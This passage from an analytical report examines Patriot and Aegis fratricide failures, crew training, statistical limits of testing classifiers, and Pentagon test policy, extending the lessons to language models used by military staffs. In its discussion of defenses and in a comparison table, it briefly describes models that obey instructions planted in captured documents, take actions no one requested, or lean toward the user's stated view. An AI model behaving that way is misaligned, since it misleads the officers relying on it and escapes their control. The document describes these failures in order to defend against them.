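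A model's speed depends on its effort setting. On Artificial Analysis's mix of knowledge work, coding and science, Gemini 4 Neon took about 21 minutes per task at its highest effort level, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 36. An officer planning tomorrow's flights can wait that long, but a watch officer facing an inbound missile would have to use a faster setting, which might have different error rates.

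Checking sources is the most direct defense against invented content. In one legal test, Artificial Analysis compares each piece of work with its source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A headquarters could apply the same rule by having a person or a second program compare each sentence with the passage it cites. This check is necessary because links alone can mislead, as some citations misled the physicians.

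This check can catch a sentence that no report supports, but it cannot catch a missing report, because there is no sentence to check. It also does not help if the cited report is false or out of date, as the target file for the school at Minab was.

Abstention works, as Google's low rates show, but it leaves many questions unanswered. Argon gave few wrong answers but left about half the questions without a full answer. A staff could accept that for questions such as whether the battery has gone, and use a model that guesses more freely to suggest leads for analysts. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *c*/(*c* + 1), which is 80 percent when *c* = 4. Applying this rule requires a model whose confidence matches its accuracy, and learned classifiers have the same calibration problem.

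Users can reduce the other problems by changing how they ask. A model is less likely to go along with a user's assumption when asked "Where is the battery, and what is the evidence for each possibility?" than when told "Confirm that the battery has left." Asking again in different words can reveal an unstable guess, because the answer may change. Two matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because both may rest on the same ten passages.

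Because a model may follow planted instructions or take actions no one requested, the software should be limited in what it can do. If a model that reads captured documents can't send messages or delete files, an instruction planted in those documents can corrupt the model's summary but do little else. The drawback is that an agent that needs approval before every step saves its user less work.

### What air-defense research foresaw

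Research on Patriot and Aegis anticipated some of these failures well. Others have only a partial precedent, and a few are new with language models.

| Failure | Foreseen? | Closest air-defense parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept an answer without checking it | Yes | The Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system |
| The user can't tell how the answer arose | Yes | Crews saw a missile symbol without the reasons for it |
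| An update brings surprises | In part | Patriot's postwar software still produced simulated fratricides |
| The model guesses instead of abstaining | In part | Patriot had an "unknown" label, but broad criteria still turned a jet into a "missile" |
| Documents contain planted instructions | In part | Jammers create false tracks but can't give the computer orders |
| An agent takes unrequested actions | In part | In Hawley's account, an order to make launchers ready led to a launch |
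| False content appears in fluent prose | New | The false altitude reports on the Vincennes came from a person |
| The answer leans toward the user's view | New | Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft whatever the crew believed |
| The answer depends on how the user asks | New | A track's label didn't depend on an operator's phrasing |
| One tool has no fixed task | New | Patriot and Aegis had a defined job |

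The entry on updates is only partial because Patriot's engineers could list the rules they had changed, while a headquarters that rents a model may know only that a new version has arrived. Even the supplier can't list everything that changed in the model.

Kahn argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, and calls it a myth that they lie in the technology. The Patriot record largely supports her, but her argument covers only part of the problem with language models. Better training might teach an officer to open the cited reports, but it would not reveal an instruction hidden in a document the officer never sees, or restore an option the model left out. Kahn also recommends testing and organizational rules, which could address both of these failures.

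The Vincennes crew believed a fighter was diving, but that belief could not change their altitude readout. A language model that agrees with its user does not provide this independent check. If one had been summarizing the situation from a prompt that already contained the words "Iranian F-14", its summary might have repeated the crew's mistake. A staff that replaces its readouts with summaries should therefore keep the original measurements visible to the person deciding.

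Language models have no fixed task, which may be the hardest of the new problems. A Patriot operator had to change a mode before the machine's role changed, and people still lost track of that role. An officer using a language model can go from correcting a memo to choosing a flight route in the same window, without changing a setting or seeing a new display. The officer's main reason to trust the route is then the model's good record on memos, which is hardly evidence about routes.

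## Training crews to know when to trust the system

In 2003, Patriot crews were confident in the system because it had succeeded against ballistic missiles, but they had little practice at noticing when it had mistaken a friendly jet for a missile. People who use language models face a similar problem, since a model's good record on memos is little evidence that its flight routes will be good. John Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory concluded that Patriot crews had to learn, one kind of situation at a time, when the system was reliable, and spent about five years trying to get the Army to train them that way.

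### What Hawley's team recommended

In October 2004, the team recommended to Major General Vane that the Army redesign the operators' job so that they really controlled engagements, and that it develop more expert crews. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) worked out the second recommendation in detail in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*.

They started from the premise that the automation makes mistakes and that its developers and users had to be "brutally honest" about them. Crews needed to know how often the system was wrong, what caused the errors and which circumstances made them more likely. Experience of those circumstances would teach a crew when to accept the system's label and when to question it.

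The Army's existing training wasn't suited to this. An Army board of inquiry had criticized Patriot training for "rote drills", in which a crew repeats a fixed sequence of steps until it is fast and accurate. That works for setting up a launcher, but an air battle has no fixed sequence. Hawley and colleagues wanted "deliberate practice", in which a coach gives the trainee a scenario chosen to exercise a particular skill, watches closely, and immediately explains why each decision was good or bad. Much of the unit training they observed was closer to free play, with crews working through a scenario and getting little feedback.

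Expertise also takes time. In 2006, a new American officer could qualify to run a Patriot engagement station in about eight months. Enlisted operators took about nine, and more than half of their initial course covered maintenance. Israeli Patriot officers needed at least 31 months, including time in a unit, and American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports needed 28 to 40. Hawley and colleagues didn't claim that either comparison gave the right length, and the figures aren't evidence that Israeli crews make fewer mistaken shots. But American Patriot crews qualified in far less than the 5,000 hours of practice that one researcher cited by Hawley's team considered the minimum for a complex job.

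### What the Army changed

The clearest change was to the Patriot system itself. After the Tornado's loss, some units had put their launchers on standby to stop automatic firing, which contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. The Army replaced this workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

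Training changed less. Hawley's team and the Army's air-defense school tested deliberate practice with soldiers from a Patriot unit, using separate training consoles and expert instructors. The trial went well. Units could then buy the consoles, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

In 2005 and 2006, the unit preparing for the postwar software test completed its scheduled training events, but its crews didn't reach their performance goals, according to Hawley. A commander who checked only the schedule would have thought the unit was ready.

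By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong. It had added oversight of engagement decisions and included situations like those of 2003 in its training. But courses were not much longer, and most of the changes were additions to old lessons. Soldiers also still left air-battle jobs before they became truly proficient, because of the Army's ordinary personnel rules, which air-defense instructors don't control.

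Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) found much the same when they interviewed trainers and watched crews prepare for overseas missions for *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. A team of Patriot experts ran three or four simulated air battles a day and could add unfamiliar events at short notice, which was close to the "unbriefed surprises" the Defense Science Board had called for. Even so, most of the work was procedural. Apart from setting priorities, crews faced a real decision only once or twice a day. When a crew did badly, it often repeated the same scenario or a close variation, which taught it the right steps for that scenario but not necessarily the reasons for them.

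The researchers also built a desktop course, which 20 soldiers tried. In each scenario, soldiers chose an action, picked the facts that had influenced them, and compared their answers with those of a panel of experts. The five modules took a little over two hours on average. Scores averaged 76 percent on the easiest module and between 42 and 53 percent on the three hardest. Afterwards, the soldiers rated their skills significantly higher in six of 11 areas, but not in dealing with wrongly classified tracks. The trial had no comparison group and no later test in a simulator, so it can't show whether the course would prevent a mistaken shot.

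Attitudes seem to have changed more than training methods. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. Not fully understanding how the system works averaged 6.9. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, and most soldiers said their training had stressed its consequences so heavily that they wouldn't simply go along with the machine.

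That is very different from a culture of unquestioning trust in the system, but it could also reflect overconfidence. Warrant officers, who tend to know the system best, were more worried about automation bias than the others were. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison, and no one tested whether the soldiers who felt safe from automation bias caught more errors.

### Why routine practice hides failures

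Suppose an aid makes one error in every hundred cases, at random. The chance that a crew sees at least one error in *n* drills is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance that a crew has seen the aid make at least one mistake is 39 percent after 50 drills and 95 percent after 300. So after 50 drills, about six crews in ten have only seen the aid get it right. An instructor can tell these crews that it makes mistakes, but their own experience suggests that it doesn't.

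Crews need to see more than one error to learn where errors happen. If an aid makes about one error per hundred cases, split evenly among three kinds, a crew has only about a 25 percent chance of seeing all three kinds in 300 drills. A more accurate aid makes its errors harder to learn. At one error per thousand cases, about three-quarters of crews would see no error in 300 drills.

Instructors therefore have to plant errors. If one label in five is wrong, a crew will see about ten errors in 50 drills. But the crew may also learn to expect one wrong label in five and hesitate over correct labels during a real attack. Hawley and colleagues describe the goal as a fine line between "blind faith and wholesale mistrust".

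An invented example shows how much the results of training depend on which labels a crew learns to doubt. The aid labels 1,000 tracks as hostile and is wrong about ten of them. Eight of those errors are among 50 tracks descending toward a friendly airfield. Before training, the crew catches 30 percent of the errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of the correct labels. After training, it catches 60 percent of the errors but wrongly overrides 5 percent of the correct labels.

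| What the crew doubts | Errors caught, out of 10 | Correct labels overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Little, before training | 3 | 20 |
| Every label, after training | 6 | 50 |
| Only labels near the airfield, after training | 5 | 2 |

A crew that is suspicious of every label catches three more errors but blocks 30 more correct shots, which could be disastrous in a missile raid. A crew that is suspicious only at the airfield catches nearly as many errors and blocks almost no correct shots, but it accepts the other 950 labels without checking and misses the two errors among them. This training also requires engineers to know where the errors cluster and tell the instructors. Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them in advance about the nature and source of its errors.

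Planted errors can also lose their value when the same ones appear in several exercises and crews learn to expect them. A crew may then correctly handle a jet with a dead transponder but still miss a false track caused by interference. Instructors need to vary the errors. They should also include cases where a suspicious-looking label is correct and hesitation lets a missile through, because a crew scored only on the errors it catches can get a perfect score by doubting everything.

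### When experience produces good judgment

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and the psychologist Gary Klein for studying how people such as firefighters make good decisions quickly. Despite their different starting points, they agreed in a 2009 paper that expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Without these conditions, experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

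Patriot crews partly meet the first condition, because missiles and aircraft obey the same physics everywhere, which makes speed, altitude and descent useful cues. But the dangerous cases involve unusual combinations of cues, and an enemy can change weapons or tactics. Feedback is the bigger problem. An air traffic controller handles many aircraft in a shift and soon sees whether each one did what was expected, whereas a Patriot crew on duty rarely fires and may never learn what a doubtful track was.

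A simulator can show at once that a track was friendly, but not always whether firing was reasonable given what was on the screen. Graves and colleagues found that Patriot experts rarely agreed on every aspect of a scenario, so they scored soldiers against a consensus. Some soldiers disputed the consensus answers. An instructor could turn such a dispute into a useful discussion, but it isn't the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein had in mind.

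Operators can learn to predict some of a learned classifier's errors. One of the drone detectors described earlier missed far more drones in urban scenes than over water. Operators could learn that pattern quickly, but only if someone told them about the missed drones, since a missed drone doesn't appear on the screen. Other errors depend on details of an image or radar signal that operators can't see, so practice won't make those errors predictable.

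Whether officers learn when to trust a language model depends on the task. An officer can check in seconds whether a cited report exists, and can learn which kinds of request tend to produce invented sources. But when the officer asks for courses of action, nothing reveals a good option that the model left out. In the experiments with language models made to give wrong answers, people became warier only when someone told them the right answers. A staff officer could therefore use a model daily for a year and become much faster with it without getting any better at judging its advice.

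### How AI-enabled units train

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, has practiced with Maven since 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In those exercises, about 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. Repeated work with the real software on realistic problems is much closer to what Hawley wanted than a classroom course. But the best-known results cover speed and staff size, not the hours of training per user or the share of false detections that trained users caught. Most of Maven's more than 100,000 users can't have had this kind of practice.

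In December 2025, the Army also announced a career field for officers in AI and machine learning, with graduate-level education. These officers could study a model's weaknesses and design drills around them for the rest of a headquarters. But they can't sit beside every user, and knowing how to build a model is different from knowing when to doubt its identification of a particular vehicle.

For everyone else, the main new effort is the curriculum that President Trump ordered in his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. The White House gave the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to develop and implement it. The curriculum is supposed to teach relevant personnel to use AI according to official guidance and keep them up to date on what current systems can and can't do. The memorandum doesn't specify training hours, skills or a test,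 and it doesn't call for measuring whether graduates catch more errors.

A short general course might increase reliance on AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The experiment compared people with different backgrounds and didn't test a course, so it doesn't prove that teaching beginners a little about AI does harm. But the result is a good reason to test how students respond to wrong advice before and after the course, instead of asking whether they feel more confident.

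Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for how well users understand a system. The Pentagon's autonomous-weapons directive already requires the services to certify operators of the weapons it covers, but it probably doesn't apply to an officer using a language model in a headquarters. A useful standard for that officer would be specific, and might require finding the unsupported sentence in a summary or noticing that a target file relies on an old photograph.

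### Updates and tools with no fixed job

Even a well-trained user's trust can become outdated. Kahn and colleagues describe this problem in cars, where a software update can change driver-assistance features overnight. In 2023, after a safety recall of two million vehicles, Tesla sent out an update meant to keep drivers more attentive. Owners received a written summary they could ignore, but no training or test. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable system tended to carry their trust over to other systems. An officer who moves from a strong commercial model to a weaker one on a classified network could make the same mistake.

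Users are unlikely to notice by themselves when an update changes an aid's error rate. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent, about 13 percent of users will still see no error in their next 100 cases, compared with 37 percent before the update. A single user can't reliably distinguish the two versions by experience, and one who happens to see no errors after the update may come to trust the worse version more.

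Air traffic controllers follow a stricter rule. A controller who moves to another center starts on-the-job training again, though experienced ones may finish sooner. This rule would be hard to apply to language models. Suppliers may replace a model every few months, so an eight-month course like Patriot's could end after the model it covered was no longer in use. The June memorandum adds to the difficulty with its instruction to agencies to speed up the adoption of the most advanced models from several suppliers. Agencies could adopt models quickly and still train crews if each new model came with a short set of drills on what had changed, but the memorandum doesn't include this.

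Those drills are harder to write for a tool with no fixed use. Graves and colleagues asked 26 Patriot experts which situations call for difficult decisions and identified nine, such as correcting a wrongly classified track or deciding whether to fight on with damaged equipment. Instructors can build a course around nine situations, but a language model in a headquarters might summarize intelligence, translate an intercepted message and compare flight routes in a single day. Each task has its own failures, and users keep inventing new tasks.

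One way around this is to approve the model only for certain tasks and train crews for those. Another is to teach habits such as opening the cited report or asking the question again without suggesting an answer. These habits are likely to remain useful after an update because they don't depend on knowing where the model tends to make errors. But they take time and work best when there is a source to open, so they would have been little help to the crew that shot down the Tornado.

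### Whether training can fix the job

Even good training may not enable most people to watch a reliable machine for hours and then catch its rare mistake in seconds. Hawley comes close to this view. He writes that people are "very poor" at the monitoring and intervention the job demands, and that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for it. In 2006, he and his colleagues already doubted that even well-prepared operators could always judge when to trust the system.

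The objection is strongest for vigilance, the ability to stay alert when nothing is happening. Drzymala and colleagues note that Patriot operators typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time in a war zone, and that vigilance is hard to train anywhere else because exercises seldom involve such long waits. An exercise full of surprises may even prepare soldiers badly, since they know something is about to happen. Shorter shifts and better alarms seem more promising than additional training.

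Training may improve a crew's judgment once they are paying attention. If a crew knows that a jet descending toward its base can look like a missile, they have a specific reason to call headquarters. That knowledge takes minutes to teach, and the crews of 2003 apparently didn't have it. But there is little direct evidence that better training reduces mistaken shots. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than similar civilians, but the two groups differed in ways besides training. The results from the desktop course cover only scores and opinions.

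Design changes such as Weapon Safe depend less on a crew's memory or alertness, because no missile launches until someone consents. But they don't replace training. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that each design change created a need for more training, since crews had to learn new procedures. Crews also need good judgment to decide when to consent, as the Tornado case showed.

Training can also become an excuse for not fixing the machine. When Hawley reviewed 20 years of Patriot evaluations, he found that officials had often dismissed problems with human performance as training issues that could be fixed later. Most were never fixed. A promise to train users of a new targeting aid deserves suspicion too, unless users who fail the training face consequences. In the Israeli system that Hawley's team studied, certified operators took regular hands-on exams, and anyone who failed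 came off alert duty automatically. An American commander who adopted that rule would sometimes have to run a battery short of crews, or take a targeting aid away from a staff that couldn't find its errors.

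## Developing and testing systems whose behavior cannot be read from rules

Patriot's developers often left problems with human performance for training to fix, partly because tests revealed the problems too late to change the design. Hawley calls this development process an "irreversible waterfall". The Pentagon writes detailed requirements first, a contractor builds a system to match, and the main tests come just before formal reviews, when the system is nearly complete. If operators find a display misleading at that point, fixing it means going back several stages. Program offices, which mostly track schedule and funding, rarely have the time or money to go back.

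Hawley wants users involved much earlier, because designers have few firm rules for dividing work between people and automation. They usually have to give a prototype to expert operators, see what goes wrong, and revise the design while it is still easy to change.

### Three accidents and an airlift

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, extends this argument to military software in general. His paper *Machine Failing* traces three accidents to the development process and compares them with one success.

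The first accident is the Vincennes shootdown. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, wanted its display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier systems and recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. The display on the Vincennes did not show this rate, so the crew had to compare altitude readings in their heads during a gun battle. According to Jaffe, the Navy contributed to the display's design by reading a requirements document and coming back for one meeting of a few hours. Fogarty's 153-page report on the shootdown does not mention RCA.

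Patriot's developers also heard from users too late. Hawley tested an early version of the controls and found them so sensitive that an insect landing on them could change a setting. The Army fielded them anyway, having already paid for them. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in its software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without a restart.

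In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship had touch-screen steering, and its crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The captain was used to running the steering system in a backup mode that removed some safeguards, partly because he couldn't understand some of its automated functions. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

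Developing software in short cycles, with constant feedback from users, succeeded in the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had built the flight-planning tool this way. When the tool began to fail under the load of 2,627 flights, the unit fixed it within 12 hours.

Ding contrasts this account with two older theories. In Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Scharre applied to Patriot, accidents result from unforeseeable interactions in complex systems. According to the theory of high-reliability organizations, experienced, safety-minded crews, such as those on aircraft carriers, can run dangerous technology safely. Ding objects that both theories start after the system has entered service. He argues that Perrow's theory can't explain accidents like Dhahran, whose causes people already knew. High-reliability theory, he says, relies on crews to make up for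 a design they can't change, and it treats working around procedures as a strength, though doing so made things worse on the McCain. He concedes that the F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory fairly well, because developers would have struggled to foresee that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks.

The cases are strong evidence that developers knew about serious faults and left them in place, but weaker evidence that waterfall development was the main cause of the failures. The battery that shot down the Tornado also lacked IFF codes and a direct link to headquarters, which no software process would have supplied. The comparison is also lopsided, with three failures from waterfall development and one success from iterative development, an airlift in which a software error might have sent a plane to the wrong country. A fairer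 test would include waterfall projects that went well and iterative ones that didn't. Ding acknowledges that one airlift proves little about years of use, and that continuous updates may not suit nuclear command systems.

### What trials must show when there is no rule to read

Once engineers suspected Patriot's clock, they could find the faulty arithmetic and work out when the error would matter. They can't do this with a learned classifier, so nearly everything a buyer knows about its reliability comes from trials. The trials have to show how often the classifier fails and in which conditions that failure rate holds.

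Suppose a classifier gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the run leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in *n* trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty trials without a failure rule out only rates above 10 percent, and showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one in 20,000 coalition flights. Showing that a new system does better would take about 60,000 friendly flights without a wrong shot.

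Good systems will often fail such a test. A classifier that fails on average once in 2,000 trials has half the failure rate that a one-in-a-thousand standard allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but they would then need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

The trials must also be independent. Three thousand images from 30 flights may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, because images from the same flight share the same aircraft, weather and background.

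The result applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. If 2,970 of the 3,000 took place over desert and 30 over cities, the city trials alone rule out only failure rates above 10 percent. When a force moves from desert to city, an example of distribution shift, most of its test evidence no longer applies. The rule also assumes that cases arrive at random, but an enemy will look for cases in which the system fails.

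Each new version of the model needs new trials, because retraining can change its answers anywhere. Repeating the old trials helps less each time, since developers who know the test cases can end up fitting the model to them. If a test range can run 100 fresh trials a day, it takes a month to collect evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, so a supplier that updates the model monthly would replace each version just as its tests finished.

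*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon operational test office's rules for testing AI-enabled weapons, addresses several of these problems. Under the manual, testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see. That set must include conditions unlike those in training, and it should grow over time. Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Testers must make it possible to detect changes in incoming data quickly, and must support ways to return to an earlier version if the new one misbehaves. The manual doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable failure rate, so a program could follow its procedures and still have too little evidence for a claim about rare errors.

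### Testing the crew and the machine together

Testing a classifier and its operators separately can give a badly wrong estimate of how many errors will get past both. Suppose the classifier labels 1 percent of friendly tracks hostile, and crews in their own test catch 90 percent of wrong labels. Testers would then expect one friendly track in 1,000 to be labeled hostile without the crew catching it. But the mistakes in the crews' test may have been easy to spot. If the classifier's real mistakes involve jets with dead transponders, which mislead people too, crews might catch only 20 percent of them, and the number missed would rise to eight in 1,000. Testers would discover this only by testing crews on the classifier's own errors.

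Test events also have to surprise the crew. Three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown, Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticized the Navy's tests of Aegis. According to Ding, crews in those tests could work out the direction, timing and type of an attack, partly because aircraft left the test area shortly before it began. A crew that knows an attack is coming doesn't have to decide whether a track is hostile, which was the decision the Vincennes crew got wrong.

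According to Hawley, errors like those of 2003 were still occurring in Patriot's later operational tests as of 2017, especially when events departed from the script. Fourteen years of fixes and revised training had not eliminated the problem, and a fully scripted test might have hidden it. The 2024 manual rightly has testers measure whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside its normal limits, and whether they notice unexpected behavior and react in time.

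However, joint tests are slow. A crew running 20 engagements a day would need 150 days to complete 3,000. A faster plan is to run the classifier alone through thousands of simulated tracks, then test crews on a sample of the mistakes it makes under deliberately harder conditions. If the classifier makes no errors in 3,000 trials, its error rate is probably below one in 1,000. If crews catch all 30 errors in a sample, they probably miss fewer than 10 percent. Each of these limits has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the combined error rate is below one in 10,000 with at least 90 percent confidence. This holds only if the sampled errors resemble those in combat. As in training, testers would also have to mix in correct labels and count how many the crews override.

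### American test rules and the office behind them

The manual, which contains the Pentagon's most detailed rules on operational testing of AI, mainly covers software trained on labeled examples, as most target classifiers are. It excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. It therefore has no procedures for testing a language model that a headquarters uses to draft target lists.

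Other offices could fill the gap. The manual makes the Pentagon's AI office responsible for issuing test methods and best practices for AI. In 2025 the department moved that office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under its research and engineering chief. Some analysts feared the office's work would get less attention after the move, but Andrew Mapes, one of its leaders, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move helps it deliver AI faster. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, calls for evaluating a system repeatedly as its abilities grow. Programs can generally ignore such guidance because only policy binds them.

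The Pentagon's binding policies still resemble Hawley's waterfall. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared them with the methods of leading companies, which bring in testers early, test in cycles and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but those for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven.

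President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered standardized methods for testing AI used in national security. The White House gave the defense secretary, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence until October 3 to submit them for review. The memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see the methods. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This last requirement could do more for test evidence than the methods or the range, because a supplier couldn't quietly replace the version that testers had examined.

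The department has shrunk the office that wrote the manual. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included test failures of an Army air-defense gun, the Sergeant York. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" as the reason. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives a lower starting count of 89, the same count of 30 after the cuts, and 45 by January 2026. An August letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), puts the budget cut at almost 80 percent.

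The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 a year later. Some of the programs it dropped had ended or merged with others. The remaining staff told GAO they had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one gap, which matters for classifiers that an enemy will try to jam. Coverage is thinnest for programs on a fast acquisition route called the middle tier. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to watch those programs more closely, but that by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110.

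Testing continues despite these cuts, because the services run their own tests and the testing office mainly approves plans and judges results. GAO's evidence of harm is mostly the staff's own warnings, and GAO has not publicly identified a weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would have caught before the cuts. But such a fault would now be harder for outsiders to discover, because the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

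Britain's nearest equivalent to the American manual is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It is less specific about test data but emphasizes accountability more, requiring the main parts of the ministry to name senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. A named officer could prevent a known fault from going years without anyone taking responsibility for it, as happened with Patriot, but would still need trials to find out how often a classifier fails.

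### Fast updates and expiring evidence

The case for faster fielding starts with how slow waterfall development is. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major weapons programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. By then, users trying a system for the first time have little chance of changing it, and an enemy's jammers will have changed many times. Douglas Schmidt, who approved the AI test manual as head of the test office, later argued in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, written with Guertin and Robert, that military advantage increasingly depends on software and that new capabilities are outpacing an acquisition system built around hardware.

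Frequent releases address much of Hawley's complaint, because users can report a confusing display and see a new one within weeks. They could also have helped at Dhahran, where the software fix existed but had not reached the battery. But a program can field a prototype quickly without consulting operators, and the test office's staff told GAO that the services might use the middle tier to avoid some tests.

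Updates also invalidate some earlier test results, depending on what changes. If engineers redesign a display and can show that the classifier behind it still receives and returns the same data, the classifier's 3,000 trials remain valid, but the joint tests with crews need repeating. If they retrain the classifier, both the trials and the crew tests need repeating. A sensible schedule would therefore update planning tools and displays often and retrain target-labeling software less often, except when an enemy's new tactic makes the old version more dangerous than an undertested new one.

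A battery could also collect evidence before switching versions. The new classifier would run beside the old one on live radar data, with only the old one connected to the crew's display, and engineers would investigate every track the two classified differently. The Pentagon's manual lists a similar technique, differential testing. Ordinary air traffic would soon supply thousands of friendly tracks but hardly any missile tracks, so engineers would learn far more about false alarms than about missed attacks. They also wouldn't find mistakes that both versions made.
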